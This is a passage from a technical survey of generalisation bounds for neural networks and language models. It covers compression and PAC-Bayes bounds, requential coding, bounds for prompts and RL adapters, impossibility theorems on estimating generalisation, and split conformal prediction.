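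Lotfi and colleagues argue that redrawn tokens are still a demanding test. Many different words can follow a given context, especially at the start of a sentence, and a long context usually occurs only once in the training data. A model that only remembers which token came next would therefore do badly on a second draw. The researchers also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, drawing the next tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with the models' average accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly.

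In some applications, such as antibody design, the old contexts are the ones that matter, because biologists often start from a known sequence and ask a model which amino acids to change. For a model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

A held-out test gives a far tighter guarantee for new documents. With Δ = 18.8, applying Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 held-out documents gives a margin of 0.23 bits at 95 per cent confidence, regardless of model size.

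Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, acknowledge that such a test would be tighter than their own bound. They apply a sparse autoencoder to a trained model. This second network represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their complexity term, P·ln(em/P) nats, measures the information needed to specify which P of the dictionary's m features occur in the data. For P = 10,000, this is at least 10,000 nats. With 50,000 text sequences, the square-root formula then gives a margin of about 6 bits, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.1 bits.

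The argument for the looser bound is that it connects generalisation with the sparsity of the model's internal activity. But both the model and the autoencoder are fixed before the evaluation, so the complexity term cannot explain why training produced a model that generalises.

### The cost of a bit per weight

The margins so far multiply a square root by Δ, the full range of the loss, although most losses are nowhere near the maximum. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, replaced Azuma's inequality with one that uses the variance of the loss. With losses in nats, their bound for the smoothed model is

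R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

where C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens D, plus a negligible term for the confidence. R(h) is again the average loss on redrawn tokens. The quantity Σ comes from comparing the loss on each token with the loss to be expected if the model's own probabilities were correct. It is small when the two stay close. The range of the loss now appears mainly through ln V, and it multiplies C instead of √C. For small C this is a large saving, similar to the saving from the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound when errors are rare.

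The paper concerns *compute-optimal* models, which have the mix of size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. A common rule is 20 training tokens per weight. If the file takes b bits per weight, then C = b·ln 2/20, whatever the size of the model. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the terms in nats are:

| Bits per weight | C·ln V | √(2C) | Older margin, with α = 0.1 |
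|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

The term Σ·√C is added to the values in the second and third columns. A gap of 1.5 nats is still large, because the typical probability given to the correct token could be 4.5 times lower on redrawn tokens than on the training data. At 1 bit per weight, the gap is 0.37 nats and the factor is about 1.5.

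Finzi and colleagues applied the bound to Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, after rounding the weights. Larger models had lower loss variance and lost less accuracy from rounding, so their bounds were better. But at a fixed number of bits per weight, C·ln V is the same for every size, so the guaranteed gap cannot shrink to zero. For the gap to do so, the information stored per weight would have to fall as models grow. The researchers estimated that it does, but their estimate was not the length of a valid code.

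### Describing a model by its training data

The estimate came from *prequential coding*, which describes a model by encoding the data used to train it. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the model's probabilities, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this for each remaining batch. At the end, the receiver has the trained model. The total code length is the sum of the training losses, so it does not depend directly on the number of weights.

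However, this code also describes every unpredictable detail of the text. At 5 bits per token, 2 billion tokens take 10 billion bits, while a model with 100 million 32-bit weights takes only 3.2 billion. Researchers therefore often subtract the length of the data encoded with the final model. The difference is a plausible estimate of how much the model has learned, but it cannot be used in a bound because no receiver could rebuild the model from a file of that length.

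Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid paying for these details by training on synthetic text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) had described an earlier version of the method. It describes a model called the student with the help of a second model, the teacher, which trains on real data:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and the seed of a random number generator.
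2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text from its own probabilities. The shared seed makes the series identical on both sides.
3. The sender accepts one candidate, using a rule that compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's. The rule ensures that the accepted batch has the same distribution as a batch drawn from the teacher.
4. The sender records only the candidate's number.
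5. Both sides train the student on the accepted batch and return to step 2.

The list of numbers is the student's description. The receiver can regenerate each accepted batch from its number and never needs the teacher or the real data. If Qₜ is the teacher's distribution over batches at step t and Pₜ the student's, the expected length of the list is at most

L = Σ [ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2·log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 ]

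with the KL divergence in bits. If the two models agree, the first candidate will do, and the step costs only a few bits however unpredictable the text is.

Suppose the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them 75 and 25 per cent. Encoding 1,000 tokens drawn from the teacher takes 1,000 bits with the student's probabilities, and about 811 even with the teacher's. Recording the index of an accepted batch of 1,000 tokens takes at most about 209 bits on average, and the KL divergence accounts for 189 of those bits.

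Finding that batch would mean searching around 2^189 candidates, so nobody could run the encoder. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student training data with the same distribution, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The bound holds if a code of this length exists, even if nobody can produce the file. The length of an actual file would vary at random, but they estimate that for a model with 100 million weights it would exceed L by less than 1 per cent with 99 per cent probability.

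Two refinements shorten the code. First, the student learns from a running average of the teacher's recent weights, which removes random fluctuations that would otherwise take extra bits to encode. Second, the researchers occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it on real data until it recovers its previous loss. The retrained teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

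### Larger models with shorter descriptions

At the same loss, larger models had shorter requential codes. This held for text and images as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold, and the longest runs used models with up to a billion weights. It also held for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Larger models learn more from each batch, so they need fewer batches to reach a given loss. Needing fewer batches does not shorten a code based on the stored weights.

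With these code lengths, the bound of Finzi and colleagues fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as models trained on 2 billion characters of OpenWebText grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character. At 20 characters per weight, the largest of these models was guaranteed a generalisation gap of at most 0.26 nats.

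That gap is per character, and a GPT-2 token covers roughly four characters of English, so the gap is about 1 nat per token. Even if Σ were zero, a gap of 0.26 nats per character would require a code of at most about half a bit per weight. At that length, C·ln V contributes less than 0.08 nats and most of the gap comes from the terms in √C, so halving the gap again would take a code nearly four times shorter per weight.

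For comparison, Qiu and colleagues computed bounds for ordinary models, generously assuming that rounding to 4 bits per weight does no harm. The requential bounds were better on compute-optimal models. With a fixed 2 billion tokens, the 4-bit bounds were competitive only for small models. For a billion weights at 4 bits each, C·ln V alone would be 15 nats, which is worse than guessing. The LLaMA2 bounds used only 2 bits per weight, however, and a 2-bit comparison would have halved C·ln V, although real 2-bit models also lose accuracy.

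The method also distinguishes kinds of data by how much a model can learn from them. When models were trained on 5 billion tokens of each kind, the codes were short for random strings and simple repeating strings, longer for images and longest for text. A prequential code, by contrast, is about as long for random strings as for text, because it includes all the unpredictable content.

Training a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the code grew, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. This fits the usual account of overfitting, but a rising bound does not prove that the true loss rises. The code can only get longer, even if later training erases what the model learned earlier, so its length may overstate how much information the final model contains.

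All of these guarantees apply to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real data. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues use bounds only the loss on tokens redrawn in contexts already seen, although they describe their result as a bound on the student's expected loss on test data.

They also suggest that the gap vanishes with scale. The number of bits per weight fell as a power law across the five largest models in each series, and if this continued indefinitely, C would approach zero. A valid code supports the bound for each model tested, but the claim that the gap vanishes for the much larger models now in use is an extrapolation from models with at most about a billion weights.

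### Prompts as short descriptions

Engineers often adapt a language model to a task by changing only its instructions. The learned object is then a sentence, which can have a very short description. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used this to bound the error of prompts for image classification. They gave each prompt a weight equal to its probability under a language model, so natural phrases added only a small penalty to the bound. With thousands of labelled examples, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

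Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same approach with about 160 examples. The task was to decide whether online comments were hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They lowered the cost of relevant prompts by calculating each prompt's probability after an introductory sentence about hate speech detection. They then searched for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the lowest training error. The bounds below hold with 90 per cent confidence and assume 160 examples for each prompt:

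| Prompt | Introduction | Cost (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | yes | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | yes | 26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | no | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.734 |
| Long definition, optimised for accuracy | yes | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |

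Encoding the best prompt takes 17.4 nats, or 25 bits. A code that gave equal length to every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary would need about 83 bits for the prompt's five tokens. The long definition had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the short question, which is consistent with overfitting in the search. However, the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment does not show that optimising the bound gives better prompts.

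A bound of 0.468 is barely better than tossing a coin. Part of the looseness comes from the formula, since inverting the kl form exactly gives about 0.37 for the same prompt. If the prompt had the same error rate on another 160 held-out examples as on the test set, those examples would give a bound of about 0.15. The prompt bound needs no extra examples, but it assumes that the language model that supplies the weights had not seen the labelled comments during training.

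### Reinforcement learning with a tiny adapter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A bound therefore has to account for randomness in the answers as well as in the choice of prompts.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle this by rewriting how the model picks a token. Adding independent random numbers from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the scores of all tokens and taking the highest gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The random numbers do not depend on the model, so the bound can treat them as part of the data. With n answers to each of m prompts and a file of L bits, the true accuracy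 is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1 + 1/√n)·√( (L·ln 2 + 2·ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

below the measured accuracy.

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained a teacher from it by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the student's final file, so the teacher's size does not weaken it. Training the student's few numbers directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds 15 points lower on average.

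The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each with 439,000 to 2.5 million training prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. The guarantee covers new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

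A held-out test would again give a tighter guarantee, and it would apply to the uncompressed teacher, which is the better model. The researchers measured the student's training accuracy on 4,096 prompts. Testing the teacher on the same number of fresh prompts, with one answer each, would have certified its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

The compression bound gives some insight into what the student learned. On the three smaller data sets, the reported penalty of 7 to 8 points corresponds to a file of about a kilobyte or less. That is too small to hold the answers to more than 400,000 prompts, so most of the student's improvement must come from changes that apply to many prompts. As with the image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights, the bound covers only what this training changed.

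## The proof that no bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

Every bound described so far is loose for some networks or data sets. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that this is unavoidable when the hypothesis class is large and the bound uses only that class, the training set and the trained predictor. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns uniform convergence, whereas this one covers every such bound, however it is derived.

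### Estimability

A tight bound is close to the true error, so it also serves as an estimate of it. Let an *estimator* E be a function that takes a predictor and a training set and returns a number. If A(S) is the predictor that algorithm A returns on sample S, a class is *(ε, δ, n)-estimable* when a single E satisfies

|E(A(S), S) − R(A(S))| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n examples. This must hold for every algorithm that returns members of the class and for every *realisable* distribution, meaning one on which some member makes no errors. Adding ε to such an estimate gives an upper bound that exceeds the true error by less than 2ε. Allowing noisy labels would only make estimation harder.

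By the theorem, if a class has large VC dimension d and there are n ≤ d/2 training examples, then for every estimator there is an algorithm and a realisable distribution for which the estimator is wrong by at least about (d − n)/(4d) roughly half the time. This lower bound is 1/8 when n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 when d is far larger than n. For an MNIST network with 326,000 weights and 55,000 training examples, using the number of weights as the VC dimension gives 0.21.

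### Labellings that fit the same data

Take four equally likely photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and a class that can produce all 16 labellings. The training set contains the first two photographs, labelled cat and dog. The trained predictor gets these right and calls the other two cats. Four sets of true labels are consistent with the training set:

| True labels of photographs 3 and 4 | True error of the predictor |
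|---|---|
| cat, cat | 0 |
| cat, dog | 0.25 |
| dog, cat | 0.25 |
| dog, dog | 0.5 |

The training set and the predictor are the same in every row, so an estimator must return the same number for all four.

The proof does the same with many photographs. Suppose there are 1,000, the training set shows 500 of them, and coin flips determine all the true labels. Compare two algorithms:

- One has a favourite labelling, which it returns whenever the training set allows, and this labelling happens to be the true one. Its error is zero.
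- The other picks at random among the 2^500 labellings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen photographs wrong, so its error is close to 0.25.

In both cases, the returned predictor is equally likely to be any of the 2^500 labellings that fit. The estimator receives the same mixture of training sets and predictors from both algorithms, so it cannot distinguish them. An estimate of 0.125 is off by 0.125 for both, and any other estimate is off by more for one of them.

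An upper bound does worse than an estimate, because it can only rarely be allowed to fall below the true error. To be valid for the random algorithm, the bound must nearly always be at least about 0.25, so it is nearly always that large for the lucky algorithm too. If the training set contains only a tiny share of the photographs, this minimum rises to about one half, which makes the bound vacuous.

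Real photographs could serve this purpose, since Inception can fit random labels on 50,000 of them. But the proof chooses labels by coin flips, and the theorem gives every labelling equal weight, although almost all labellings are noise that nobody would try to learn. Gastpar and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and distribution.

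### Learning well and knowing it

Knowing the algorithm can make its true error much easier to estimate. If an algorithm always returns the same predictor whatever the data, its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider estimators that have a complete description of the algorithm, and prove that a trade-off remains.

Suppose an algorithm learns one group of tasks with an error below ε. These tasks belong to a larger collection that no algorithm can learn as a whole, and this algorithm has an error above α on many of the others. If the two groups often produce identical training sets, the algorithm often returns the same predictor for both. The estimate of its error is then also the same, and that estimate must be wrong by at least (α − ε)/2 for one of the groups.

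Parity functions provide an example. A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so when the true function is a parity, a learner that returns a parity function has an error of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose a learner for three-bit strings prefers functions that ignore the first bit. Its training examples are 110 and 011, both labelled 1. Two parity functions fit them. One returns the second bit, and the other returns 1 when exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. The learner chooses the first function, so its error is zero if that is the true function and 1/2 if the other one is. Even someone who knows exactly how the learner works cannot tell from these two examples which error it has.

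For learners with this kind of preference and fewer training examples than bits, every estimator of the true error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.14 on some task. The probability is at least 0.32 if the learner is deterministic and has six or more examples. With sums modulo 11 instead of parities, there are 11 labels and the error is either 0 or 10/11. No estimator can then be guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true error more than 60 per cent of the time, while picking one of the two values at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

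Fully connected networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed networks can learn suitable subsets of them with SGD. The theorem therefore applies to some neural networks, but the example is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers. Gastpar and colleagues also show that an algorithm can learn badly and still have a generalisation error that is hard to estimate, so giving up accuracy does not solve the problem.

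Ten fresh labelled examples would settle the three-bit case, because a wrong parity function would label all ten correctly only about one time in a thousand. Neither theorem applies to held-out data, because those data did not influence the choice of predictor.

### Which published bounds the theorem covers

Gastpar and colleagues think their first theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, sharpness measures, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and some compression bounds, because none of these formulas explicitly contains a property of the algorithm or the distribution.

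A margin bound illustrates the problem. Points are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, and a plane through the centre separates the two classes. An algorithm biased towards that plane returns it and makes no errors. But some training points lie very close to the plane, so the margin is almost zero and the margin bound is large.

They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree about the list. One possible objection is that practical tasks do not meet their definition of overparameterisation, which requires a collection of tasks that no algorithm can learn from n examples. Another is that a bound need not be tight for every algorithm and distribution, because anyone can compute it for a trained network and check whether it is useful.

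The second objection is persuasive for certification. Gastpar and colleagues point out that Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.161 on MNIST depends on unstated assumptions, for instance that SGD finds a flat region near its starting point. These assumptions affect only the bound's tightness. If one fails, the formula gives a large value, as it did for random labels, but the guarantee still holds. The theorem matters more to someone who gets a large value, because that value may come from a network that generalises poorly or from one that generalises well but does not suit the formula.

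Unstated assumptions matter more when a bound is meant to explain why training worked. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every bound for overparameterised models specify the distributions on which it should be tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off. Conditional-mutual-information bounds already depend on both the algorithm and the distribution, but Gastpar and colleagues think the tight ones explain no more about why training worked than a validation set does.

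### Stable algorithms

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, ask which algorithms have tight bounds on a fixed collection of distributions. They prove that an algorithm has a tight bound if removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. To estimate such an algorithm's error, we can remove a few examples, retrain on the rest and test the new predictor on the removed ones. This gives a fair estimate of the new predictor's error, and because the algorithm is stable, the original predictor's error is nearly the same.

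Some preferences make an algorithm too unstable for its error to be estimated accurately. One example is a learner that chooses from about 2^n functions, any two of which disagree on roughly half of all inputs, and returns one that fits its n examples whenever one exists. Gastpar and colleagues prove that when the distribution is drawn at random from a suitable collection, every estimator of this learner's error is wrong by about 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

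They also find such a set of functions inside every class of large VC dimension d, but only for training sets of up to √d/10 examples, which is 100 examples when d = 1,000,000. Whether the result extends to training sets of about √d to d examples remains an open question, and Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST networks fall in that range.

More generally, how tight an estimate can be depends on how much the true error still varies once the training set is known. In the three-bit example, if all parity functions are equally likely at the start, the true error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 1/4, so no estimate can have a smaller root-mean-square error. When the variation is small, the average true error given the training set is a good estimate.

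### Thresholds on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds can fail even on very easy problems. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran use a threshold k to label whole numbers, with −1 for numbers up to k and +1 for larger numbers. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to ensure, with 99 per cent confidence, that any threshold that fits them has an error below 1/4, however many numbers there are.

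Suppose a learner places its threshold at the largest example labelled −1. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the 2^64 numbers that 64 bits can represent, and the true threshold is in the middle. With 50 examples, the learner's average error is about 2 per cent. But its threshold could land on so many positions that no prior can give them all much probability, and even the best prior gives an average KL divergence of about 41 nats. Without the confidence term, the square-root form of the bound is then 0.64 and the kl form is 0.56, both above the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

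Rounding the threshold to one of 100 evenly spaced positions would reduce the KL divergence to at most ln 100, or about 4.6. However, another distribution might place all its inputs between two of those positions. Livni and Moran prove that for any learner, training set size and number N, there is a realisable distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds N or the true error exceeds 1/4. This holds for every prior, including one that depends on the distribution.

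The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any sufficiently large structure contains regular patterns. Any large enough set of numbers has a large subset on which the learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the examples rather than their values, so rounding gives no advantage there.

"Large enough" means far larger than any computer could store. The theorem implies that the number of examples needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as fast as log* n, where n is the number of possible inputs. log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n to reach 1 or less, and for n = 2^64 it is only five. In the 64-bit example, a uniform prior gives a kl bound of about 5 per cent with 1,000 examples. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes cannot account for all learning, but it does not prevent useful bounds at practical sizes.

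According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that its theorem addresses a PAC-Bayes bound that is far from the tightest, and that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the tighter kl form can fail too, and that the result extends to any class that contains thresholds, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

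Assuming a margin between the classes can remove the difficulty. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) studies priors that are the same for all distributions. With such a prior, no successful learner for thresholds on the real line keeps the KL divergence small relative to the number of examples. For linear classifiers with a margin, some learner has a KL divergence that grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. The learner does not have to specify the boundary's exact position, because the margin leaves room for small changes to it.

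### Gradient descent on convex problems

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar failure for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. With suitable settings, a stability argument proves that the generalisation gap of gradient descent shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the number of weights. Information-theoretic bounds are proportional to √(I/n), where I measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training examples.

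In the construction, each example is a long string of random bits. By chance, some positions contain 0 in every training example. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions differently from the rest, so the positions can be read from the trained weights. With 10 training examples, each string has 153,600 bits, and about 150 positions are 0 in all ten. A fresh string would have zeros in all of those positions with probability about 2^(−150), so anyone with the weights can tell whether a given string was in the training set. As n grows, I grows at least in proportion to n, so the bound does not shrink, although the true gap does.

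Adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, as many PAC-Bayes analyses do, does not make the bound tight. The construction has so many weights that noise strong enough to hide the revealing positions also changes the loss substantially. Haghifam and colleagues extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds and say it casts doubt on using equal noise in every weight to study deep learning. However, the evidence about real networks is indirect, because the number of weights in the construction more than doubles with each additional training example.

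### Simplicity and the choice of prior

These limits are relevant to the dispute over whether simplicity explains generalisation. Wilson holds that deep learning works through soft preferences, meaning that a network can represent almost any function but training favours simple ones that fit the data. PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds account for this preference because they give some predictors more weight without excluding the others.

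Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects an individual predictor's simplicity with generalisation. The weighted union bound is such a theorem, so the objection fails if taken literally. But they also consider compression bounds such as those of Lotfi and colleagues, and object that these are tight only when the predictors that fit the data are compressible under the prior, which they regard as an assumption about the learning problem.

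Wilson is partly right. Researchers must fix the prior before seeing the data, but they need not assume it suits the problem, because they can measure the compressed file afterwards.

The contrast between classes and individual predictors is also weaker than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. They accept the classical guarantee for *structural risk minimisation*, which divides a large class into a series of smaller classes and allows a larger gap for the more complex of them. They also note that Wilson's theorem is essentially an instance of this method. If each smaller class contains just one predictor, the classical guarantee becomes a weighted union bound for individual predictors.

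But the theorem does not require the favoured predictors to be simple in the ordinary sense, only that somebody singled them out in advance. Somebody could give 10-bit codes to 1,000 networks with haphazard weights and much longer codes to everything else. The bound would be equally valid, and it would be tight for any of those 1,000 networks that happened to fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about classes, noting that a small class of very complicated predictors has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones.

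A prior can give a tight guarantee to only a tiny share of the labellings that a large class can produce. Suppose that a class can produce every two-class labelling of 120,000 images, and that 60,000 of the images are available for training. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, a labelling's description must be no longer than 1,700 bits. At most 2^1,700 of the 2^120,000 labellings can have descriptions that short, so any prior gives a guarantee this tight to at most one labelling in 2^118,300. This agrees with the estimability theorem, under which every bound is loose for most labellings.

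Choosing a prior therefore means assuming which labellings occur in practice. Priors that favour networks with short codes have worked well on photographs, but the bound cannot explain why. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that a full explanation must also include the fact that compressible networks fit the data.

They discuss several candidates for that fact. The way people collect and sort data may itself create simple patterns. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks are well suited to exploit statistical regularities in natural images, including power-law correlations. Such explanations may not carry over to other data. Teney and colleagues argue that the bias of standard ReLU networks towards simple functions suits image classification but can hurt performance on tabular data. A prior that gives tight bounds for photographs could then give loose ones for a table of medical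 records.

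## Conformal prediction sets for a trained classifier

A bound on average error doesn't show which of a classifier's answers to trust. *Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels for each image rather than one label, and guarantees how often these sets contain the true label. It leaves the trained network unchanged and needs no prior, margin or short description. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form in 1998. Engineers mostly use a simpler version from 2002, split conformal prediction, which needs a *calibration set* of held-out examples.

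### From scores to a set of labels

Take a trained classifier for 1,000 classes and a calibration set of 1,000 labelled images. For an image x and a candidate label y, let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to y. The *score* measures how badly the label fits:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x)

To get sets that contain the true label 90 per cent of the time:

1. Compute the score of each calibration image with its true label.
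2. Sort the 1,000 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 901st smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, output every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.93, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7 per cent. If the classifier assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 55 per cent for husky, 31 for malamute, 9 for Samoyed and less than 7 for any other label, the set contains those three breeds. If it assigns another photograph a probability of 99 per cent for toaster, the set contains only that label.

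With n calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, 0.9 · 1,001 is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score.

### The rank argument

The proof is easiest to see with nine calibration images and a threshold equal to the largest of their scores. The true label of a new image has a tenth score. If all ten images come from the same source in random order, each of the ten scores is equally likely to be the largest. The new score therefore exceeds the threshold with probability 1/10, and in that case the prediction set leaves out the true label.

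The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. With 1,000 calibration images, the argument has three steps:

1. The network is fixed, so the 1,001 scores are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, the rank of the new score among them is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,001.
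2. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at most the 901st smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 900 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is at most 901.
3. The probability of such a rank is 901/1,001, or 0.9001.

Ties can only raise this probability. Using the 900th smallest score as the threshold would have given 900/1,001, or 0.8991, slightly below 90 per cent. With fewer than nine calibration images, even the largest score is too low a threshold to guarantee 90 per cent coverage, so the method has to output every label.

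The guarantee holds for a network of any size because the proof uses only the order of 1,001 numbers. A bound based on training error must account for the selection of one network from a huge class. Here the calibration data determine only the threshold, and the rank argument accounts for this dependence exactly.

The calibration data must be used only for calibration. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how the guarantee can fail otherwise. If someone calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, the rank argument no longer applies because the choice of model depends on the calibration data.

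### What the 90 per cent refers to

The guarantee is of *marginal coverage*, the probability that a set contains the true answer, averaged over all inputs and over random draws of the calibration set. It does not mean that the set of three dog breeds has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answer. It also does not apply to a user who acts only when the set contains a single label, because coverage among those images may be lower than 90 per cent.

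In practice an engineer draws one calibration set and keeps its threshold. The coverage on future images is then a fixed but unknown number, the share of the score distribution at or below q. To find how this number varies between calibration sets, replace each score by its percentile in that distribution. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 901st smallest of 1,000 such numbers. This quantity has a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Other sizes of calibration set give the following spread:

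| Calibration images | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) | Coverage exceeded by 95 per cent of calibration sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 84.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 88.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 89.5 |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives coverage well below the target. The share of correct sets in a finite batch of new images varies even more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of this share. For 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 1,000 new ones, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points.

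A slightly higher threshold protects against an unrepresentative calibration set. Taking the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st ensures that at least 90 per cent of calibration sets give coverage of 90 per cent or more. This stronger guarantee requires independent examples, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores are close to their true distribution.

Higher coverage targets need many more calibration examples. To be 95 per cent confident of the coverage, an engineer needs at least 29 examples for a target of 90 per cent, 299 for 99 per cent and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent. The same numbers of failure-free trials on held-out data would certify failure rates of at most 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent.

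### Coverage and set size on ImageNet

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment of just this size. The researchers took a trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In each of 1,000 trials they drew 1,000 images at random for calibration and measured coverage on the other 49,000. Besides the ordinary threshold, they tried three stricter ones, each designed so that at least 90 per cent of calibration sets reach the target:

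| Threshold | Mean coverage (%) | Calibration sets that reached 90% coverage (%) | Mean number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 90.1 | 54.7 | 1.8 |
| Exact binomial correction | 91.2 | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Bernstein's inequality | 92.7 | 99.6 | 2.4 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 93.4 | 100.0 | 2.7 |

The ordinary threshold reached its target coverage on average, but it did so for little more than half of the individual calibration sets. The expected share under the Beta distribution is about 52 per cent. The exact correction added only 0.2 labels to the average prediction set, compared with 0.9 for the correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the loosest of the test-set bounds.

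An average of two labels out of 1,000 is informative, but it comes from the network's accuracy, not from the theorem. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) show the effect of a better model using CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that can classify photographs from class names alone. On 11 image data sets with a 90 per cent coverage target, the prediction sets contained 4.8 labels on average. Adapting the classifier to each task with half of the calibration images reduced the average to 2.2. With a 95 per cent target, the average fell from 7.9 to 3.3. Mean coverage met the target in every case.

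Adapting the classifier left fewer images for calibration, and coverage varied about 20 per cent more between calibration sets. *Full conformal prediction* avoids this trade-off by using all the labelled data for both training and calibration. For each candidate label, it adds the new image with that label to the data, retrains the model, and checks whether the new example's score is unusually high compared with the others. The rank argument still holds if the training method ignores the order of the examples, because it then treats the new example like the rest.

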